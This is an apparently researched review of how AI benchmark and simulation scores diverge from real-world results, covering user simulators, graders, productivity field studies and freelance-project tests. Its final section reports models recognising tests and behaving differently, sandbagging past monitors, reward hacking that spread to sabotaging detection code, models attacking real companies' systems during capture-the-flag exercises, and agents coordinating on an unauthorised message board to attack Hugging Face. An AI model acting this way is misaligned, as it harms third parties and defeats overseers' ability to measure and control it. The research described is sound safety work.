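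Newer methods train or test simulators for realism more directly. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator for replies that a judging model can't distinguish from the real user's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses 4,000 held-out conversations to check whether simulated users criticise the assistant when real users do. A simulator could do well on both measures and still give the wrong success rate for an agent.

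### When the customer and the grader disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated the service. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had marked as failed and in 67% of those it had marked as passed. They judged the other 33% of the passed conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants were therefore no more likely to consider the task done when the grader had passed the conversation.

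The average success rates don't show this disagreement. The percentages imply that people judged about 68% of all conversations successful, close to the grader's 63.6%, yet people and the grader disagreed about nearly half of the conversations. People also gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again whether the grader had passed or failed the conversation.

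The customers' judgement isn't always better than the grader's. They could see the conversation but not the database, so they might have been satisfied with a refund that the agent had booked to the wrong order. The grader may also have been right to pass some conversations that left the customer without a result. When participants said that company policy had blocked their request and that the agent had explained this clearly, the grader passed 81% of the conversations, and refusing may have been correct in those cases. But later audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks and rewards, so some of the conversations that the grader failed may have contained legitimate solutions.

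GPT-5.1's ratings were a poor substitute for the customers' ratings. On the same conversations, GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Differences between groups of customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. GPT-4o was the agent on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each one, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design.

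With participants in the United States, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%. The difference in averages is small, but the differences on some groups of tasks are larger. With simulated customers, the agent had never completed some tasks and had completed others 60% of the time; with people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the first group and 39.0% on the second.

The first of these differences may be partly due to how Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent would probably have succeeded on some of the "0%" tasks in further runs with the same simulator. Task selection explains the drop from 60% to 39% less well, although with only three tasks per level, chance could have had a large effect.

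Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups. In the United States, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The results for participants aged 18 to 34 were:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulated success rates |
|---|---|---|
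| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, even after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The simulated average of 50% was about right for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second, so no single correction would work for both. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but the second figure comes from only 22 people. Seshadri and colleagues selected participants by race and dialect together, so the comparison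 doesn't isolate the effect of dialect.

Changing the model that plays the customer can also raise the score without any change to the agent. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### What role-playing does to the results

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They held the agent responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the customer responsible for 40.0% and 62.2% respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's errors and see too few cases where the customer had been unclear or had misunderstood.

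Some of the human errors may be artificial, though, because the participants were following written instructions and it's easy to misread a stranger's shopping problem. Someone returning their own air purifier knows what they want. But real customers may be harder to serve in other ways, because they have money at stake and nobody has given them a summary of their case. It's unclear which way these differences bias the results.

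Zhou and colleagues' study shares this limitation and has others. They used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which the participant had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject conversations with confused customers, the remaining ones made the agent's task look too easy. The participants could also see some of the agent's intermediate steps, which may have affected their ratings. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and ranked the simulators in much the same order, but they didn't test that agent with people.

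### Maintainers in place of automatic tests

The same design can test a grader. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified. They decided whether they would accept each patch into their project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The tests and the maintainers graded the same patches, so this comparison is cleaner than the customer studies, where every conversation is different.

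Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, which turns a 34% approval rate into a score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

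Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the problem required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If that is too strict, the true gap is smaller. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of the problems. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many more tests that reject correct work, but the audit concentrated on problems that a model often failed.

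The result doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems. The maintainers were also reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several models have since surpassed.

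### A simulated vending machine and real shops

Replacing an entire simulated business with a real one is harder. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. The individual decisions are easy, but performance often gets worse over long runs. The Decoder reports that a Claude model wrongly concluded that it had to close the business, tried to contact a non-existent FBI office and then refused all further instructions.

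Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the test, then gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and let employees talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Even this shop was partly simulated, since Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler and the model's email tool couldn't send real emails.

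Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports better results with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, with weeks of negative profit margin largely disappearing. But Anthropic had also changed the tools and instructions. For example, the model could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic considers such compulsory procedures among the most effective changes, so the newer models don't account for all of the improvement. Employees could still lead the models into bad agreements, including a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which American law forbids.

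Neither post gives a simulated score for the same model with the same tools, so the comparison can't measure the sim-to-real gap. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, however, the second version of the simulation draws on lessons from real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

Comparing recent profits from the simulation and a real shop would be misleading. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 had finished a simulated year with an average balance of $11,182, the highest of three competing models. Andon Labs also runs a real San Francisco shop, Andon Market, with an AI manager called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* says that the company gave Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. The shop had soon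 lost about $13,000, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September account that the shop had no customers and was still losing money. But the shop's rent is $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year, about eight times Opus 5's simulated balance, so a manager of the same ability could make money in the simulation and lose it in the shop.

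*AutoVend* (2026), another simulated vending test, points out that final balances also reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Specific mistakes are easier to compare. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. Some runs of the original simulation similarly went wrong when models forgot their orders.

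### Which parts mislead most, and whether training makes it worse

The grader seems to be the most misleading part of these simulations. Scores fell by 24 points when maintainers replaced tests, but by at most 14 points when people replaced simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' comparison with general-purpose models. τ-bench's grader also disagreed with the customers about nearly half of the conversations. Simulated customers distort the average score less, but the distortion varies between groups of people, and they misrepresent why agents fail. This ranking is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks. None measured the effect of replacing the simulated company or its software.

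They also measure the gap at only one point in time, but a gain from training is overstated only if the gap grows during training. METR's comparison of successive models offers a little evidence on whether it does. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than test scores. Successive models also differ in much more than their training environments, so even a clear trend would not show that the environments had caused it.

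Training against simulated customers could widen the gap. If the customers always volunteer their order numbers, the agent gets no extra reward for asking and may learn to act on the first message alone. The gains on τ²-bench from Agent World Model, Simia and DeepSeek's generated environments were all measured with simulated customers, so they can't show whether this happened.

A direct test would measure an agent's success with people before and after training it against simulated customers. Published experiments of this kind seem to be rare. Wang and colleagues, for instance, train the simulator rather than the agent that serves it. The tests with people need not be prohibitively expensive. Two rounds of 495 conversations each, the number in Zhou and colleagues' study, would measure the real gain to within about 6 percentage points if the conversations are treated as independent.

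## Field studies of models at work

Even the tests with human customers used invented orders and written instructions. In field studies, people use models for work that they or their employers need done, so the results can show whether rising scores come with more finished work. They can't show how much of any increase comes from training in synthetic environments, because customers receive all the changes in a new model together. No published field study has isolated that effect, which would require a developer to train two versions of a model that differ only in their synthetic environments and assign them to customers at random.

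Field results also depend on more than the model. A model's ability is what it can do when given a task, whereas output is what the people and organisations using it finish. Suppose a new feature takes a team ten hours: four to write the code and six to agree on the design, review the code and release it. If a model halves the writing time, the feature takes eight hours and the team's output rises by 25%. Even a model that wrote perfect code instantly would raise output by only 67%. Output can also rise with no change in ability if more people use the model or if people use it for more of their work.

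If scores rise and output lags behind, the skill the model showed in tests may not have transferred to real tasks. Alternatively, the skill may have transferred, but slow review, patchy adoption or some other part of the work holds output back. Or the study may have used models that are now outdated. The first explanation calls for better environments, the second for a better organised company, and the third for a newer study.

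### More code, but not as many more releases

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's pull requests before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters had already produced far more than their colleagues before they started using AI.

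| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline, but some of that increase came from company-wide changes unrelated to any one developer's use of AI. After allowing for these, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using it, and the rest of the increase came as they used it more. This later increase is less certain, because developers who write more code also use more AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had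 not yet adopted AI, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% effect is not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the typical pull request grew. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat.

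Whether a change was merged or later reversed is only a weak sign of its quality, though. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mainly by handing review to AI tools and approving more changes without comment. A merge under those conditions is weaker evidence than the verdicts of the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR without knowing who wrote them. A reversal happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change.

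The company's developers gained access to three new Claude models during the study, so He and colleagues tried to measure how much each release had contributed. As a check, they added an imaginary release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Their data therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use, let alone isolate the effect of any one stage of the models' training.

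Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured software releases and app use as well as the amount of coding. They combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared developers who started using a tool with similar developers who did not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Software releases rose by only 30%. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

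Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that production needs the two in fixed proportions and a large number would mean that one can easily replace the other. In the standard formula with this elasticity and equal weights,

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. If A rises without limit, output rises by 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a huge increase in coding can have little effect on releases.

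The same pattern could arise if much of the new code isn't good enough to release, which would put the bottleneck partly in the models' ability rather than in human review. Some of the extra commits may also be the same work saved in smaller pieces. A human bottleneck is plausible, especially given what happened to reviewers in He and colleagues' company, but the fall from 180% to 30% doesn't establish it.

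### Randomised trials with programmers and laboratory novices

Randomisation avoids the bias that arises when keen or productive people choose to use AI more. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to make them faster. The models are now so old that this result is mainly of historical interest, but repeating the trial has proved difficult.

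METR began a larger trial in August 2025. According to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), feedback from participants convinced it that the new data were unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. If they held back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial would understate the benefit. METR believes that newer models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest.

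The earlier trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the later data, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Neither figure corrects for the tasks that developers withheld.

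People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group examined, perhaps because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the first trial. The survey doesn't strictly contradict the trials, because it asked about value rather than time, but that gap is a good reason not to rely on it.

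The best randomised evidence outside programming comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which assigned 153 novices to do laboratory biology with or without help from language models. Both groups had little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. Of those with model help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

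Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with the models having cut the odds of finishing by four-fifths or having tripled them. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does little to show that they gave no help.

Models looked far more useful in tests on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% with ordinary internet access to over 17%, after statistical adjustment. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. Assisted novices often came close to human experts or beat them. The exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which novices without models scored slightly higher (0.582 compared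 with 0.534).

The participants and tasks differed between the two studies, so the contrast doesn't measure a sim-to-real gap, but it suggests that answering biology questions is a poor proxy for guiding a novice through an experiment. The models may have given bad advice, but a novice with perfect advice can still pipette badly or fail to notice a contaminated culture. Giving the same models to trained technicians would help separate these causes, because technicians could follow good advice correctly. No one seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so the trial can't show how much current models would help.

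### Whole projects without a company around them

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* removes most of the human bottlenecks by giving an agent entire freelance projects. The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work, so nobody has to adopt the tool, review a draft or schedule a release. Professionals had already completed all 240 projects, which include product renderings, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where a majority consider the agent's work at least as good.

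The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the new results to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1%. A score of 15.8% would be 38 of 240 projects, and 16.1% would be 37 of 230. Scale Labs keeps ten of the projects public, so the two scores may differ only because they include different projects. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

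Some of the increase came from a better set-up. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. The new ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Even so, Fable 5 failed on about 84% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's attempts, including a ring design with crude prongs, and says none of them would pass as finished work. In another attempt, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was untextured and malformed.

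That picture also shows why automatic grading is hard here. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. It tuned the judge so that its overall pass rate on four older systems matched the human one, then applied it to two newer models:

| Models | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
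| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the human graders' pass rate grew as the models improved. Between the older systems and Opus 4.8, the judge's rate rose by about 16 points and the human graders' rate by 5, so only about a third of the apparent improvement was real. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for measuring how much they have improved.

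The gap may have grown for reasons other than training. The tuning guaranteed a close match on the older systems, and the new set-up had agents revise their work until an AI critic approved it, which may favour work that AI judges rate highly. But developers also train models using scores from language-model graders, and a model that learned to produce what those graders score highly would show the same pattern. Running older models in the new set-up and scoring their work with both kinds of judge would show how much of the gap came from the set-up.

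The projects are closer to paid work than most benchmark tasks are, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. For example, the index leaves out any project that required talking to the client. A model could therefore score highly and still be unable to replace a designer whose clients change their minds.

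Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on research, which is less well defined than a freelance commission. The agents attempted the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results.

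The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. They ran on Opus 4.8, and a check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results, so outdated models are a less likely explanation here than in the laboratory trial. A shortage of reviewers or a reluctance to use AI does not explain the result either. The experiment suggests that the agents' ability is limited in open-ended work, where no automatic check can determine which idea is worth pursuing. However, it covers only two papers, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own.

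### What OpenAI's researchers get done

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a much larger number of research tasks. An automated classifier examined the jobs that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

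In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam draws a pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's chart. He counts only the tasks that agents completed without intervention. By that standard, they succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. Naam infers from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage about four hours at that rate, 16 times the figure inside OpenAI. July's results were also similar to the average for the whole period, so he sees little sign of progress.

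Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, and the differences matter a great deal. A benchmark gives the agent complete instructions and nobody to ask. In real work, a researcher may correct an agent for taking a slow route even if it would have finished the task eventually, so an intervention does not prove that the agent would have failed. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI says they now hand over longer and higher-level work. If they give better models harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while ability improves. The classifier's estimates add further uncertainty. Hours may also be a poor common scale, since across the Remote Labor Index's varied projects, agents did not fail more often on those that took people longer.

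In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% figure grew from June to October, but much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. He suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark them as passed or failed. Training environments with automatic graders favour the same tasks for the same reason, so a model may get the most practice on the kind of work that benchmarks over-represent.

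Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, and replies have mostly disputed his wider claim that this will not soon lead to a runaway "intelligence explosion". Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* counters that claim with a METR report on Anthropic's measures of its own acceleration, and with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, at which models suddenly became very good. Neither explains away the frequent interventions, because researchers can work faster and produce more with agents that need steering, even if the agents' unaided ability remains limited.

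### Telling the explanations apart

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to separating the three explanations for a shortfall. Its agents work alone, so slow reviewers or reluctant users can't explain the failures. Its organisers can rerun the same projects with each new model, which shows how quickly results go out of date. The 2.5% from October 2025 was off by a factor of six within nine months. The projects that Fable 5 still failed are evidence of limited ability, at least with the tools and budget it had.

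A model that can't design a ring for a client may never have learned to design one in training, so its failure doesn't by itself show that a skill failed to transfer. Only the model's developers have its scores on similar design tasks in its training environments, before and after training. To show failed transfer, they would need to compare those scores with human verdicts on the real projects.

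Demirer and colleagues have the most useful design for studying bottlenecks because they measured several stages of the same production process. A company could settle whether human capacity or code quality held releases back by giving randomly chosen teams extra reviewers and testers while leaving the model unchanged. Those teams should release more software if human capacity is the constraint, whereas the extra reviewers would mostly reject more code if its quality is too low.

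## Behaviour in and out of tests: experiments and incident reports

Tests can also be a poor guide to how a model behaves at work, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. In some incidents in 2026, models attacked real companies' computers while their written reasoning treated those computers as part of an exercise. Training in synthetic environments could plausibly encourage both problems, since it exposes a model to thousands of artificial workplaces and few real ones. There is good evidence that both problems occur, but much less about what causes them.

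### Detecting test recognition

The simplest method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and count how often it mentions being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used this method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

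That count misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. It can also rise when the model hasn't become better at recognising tests, for instance if training leads it to write more about how someone will grade its work. The tenfold increase is therefore good evidence that the model's reasoning changed, but weaker evidence that it became ten times better at recognising tests.

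OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates two behaviours that such a count can mix up. "Verbalized metagaming" is any written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A model that writes "this looks like a test" and then does the task normally has engaged only in verbalized metagaming.

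These counts are hard to compare across models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. If Astra mentioned tests less often than Sol, it might be recognising fewer of them or just writing less about them. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI removed a plot comparing the metrics, to reduce confusion, and stressed that it measures only the metagaming that a model puts into words.

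Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. They record its internal activity while it reads known tests and real requests, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A probe can detect recognition that the model never writes down, but it may also respond to exam-like wording that has no influence on what the model does. To check for this, researchers can suppress the activity that the probe detects and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported that misaligned behaviour rose moderately in some cases.

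Researchers can also change how realistic a scenario looks while keeping the same temptation in it. If the model behaves worse in the more realistic version, a likely reason is that it recognised the less realistic one as a test, although the added details may have made the task harder or the temptation stronger.

Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence that their models took covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, less often when aware of being tested. The study's main result was that a special kind of training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also mentioned tests more often after this training, so the researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the drop.

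### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests. It misbehaves at rate m₁ in those tests and at rate m₀ in the ones it takes for real work. Then

measured rate = q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀

If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time, raising the share of tests it recognises (q) from 2% to 20.6% lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 7.9%. A developer would see misbehaviour fall by about a fifth, although the model would behave as before with customers.

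The bias can also go the other way. If the model treats tests it recognises as harmless games and misbehaves in 30% of them, the same change in q raises the measured rate from 10.4% to 14.1%. A developer who doesn't know how a model responds to tests it recognises can't tell whether to correct the measured rate up or down.

If a model recognises a test, its measured capability can also be too low or too high. The model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might try harder and tailor its work to the grader. OpenAI reports that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them. This result does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted.

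The same caution applies to improvements in conduct. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that drop could be because Astra is better at recognising the simulation or reveals less in its reasoning. OpenAI lists test recognition among the limits on its alignment results.

### When cheating in training spreads

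In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether reward hacking does harm outside the environment where it occurs. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it further on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models.

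The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing a coding task. It cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. These behaviours appeared at about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, which suggests that the cheating caused them.

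Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

The most informative remedy, which the researchers call "inoculation prompting", was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the spread depends on whether the model treats the cheating as breaking a rule. If it does, rewarding the cheating may teach it to break rules in general.

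The researchers told the model how to cheat and chose environments where cheating was possible, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training. The invented documents might also have taught the model to associate cheating with other bad conduct, although the version that used a prompt instead makes this a less complete explanation. Most of the tests of misbehaviour were staged, and the model could have recognised them as tests, which could have biased the results in either direction.

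The study also did not compare artificial environments with real ones. A real code repository with a weak test suite would reward the same cheating, so the evidence concerns faulty rewards rather than synthetic environments themselves.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for cases where a model had reached the internet without permission. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs had led to unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems.

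All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the exercises. The instructions did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

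Three models were involved, and each reacted differently to signs that its target was real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic concludes that the models that carried on did so because they assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but it reports this reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs.

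Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. It never reconsidered, and when automated scanners started to install the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

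An unreleased research model also broke into a real company's application after failing to reach its fictional target. Later in the run, it found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic notes that the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better. But Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison. Each model had a different scenario and saw different clues, so the research model may have come across a clearer clue.

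Mythos 5's error can be understood as a strong expectation outweighing good evidence. Suppose a model initially puts the odds of being in a simulation at 1,000 to one, because its instructions say it is in one and nearly all such exercises are simulated. It then finds evidence that is 100 times as likely on a real network as in a simulation. The odds still favour a simulation by ten to one. Yet a one-in-eleven chance of attacking a real company should be enough to stop it, because the harm would be serious and stopping would only mean failing an exercise. Anthropic similarly concludes that, whatever Mythos 5 believed about its setting, the lengths it went to in publishing the package fell short of ideal behaviour.

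These written conclusions show directly what the models' reasoning contained, but not everything that influenced them. Anthropic has published most of the evidence only in summary, to protect the organisations affected. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgement fits the false instructions better than Opus 4.7's decision to carry on.

### Agents that recognised the boundary

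In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

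These agents do not seem to have mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. METR saw no case in which an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and others questioned whether taking part was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one declined to join because it considered the activity malicious. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

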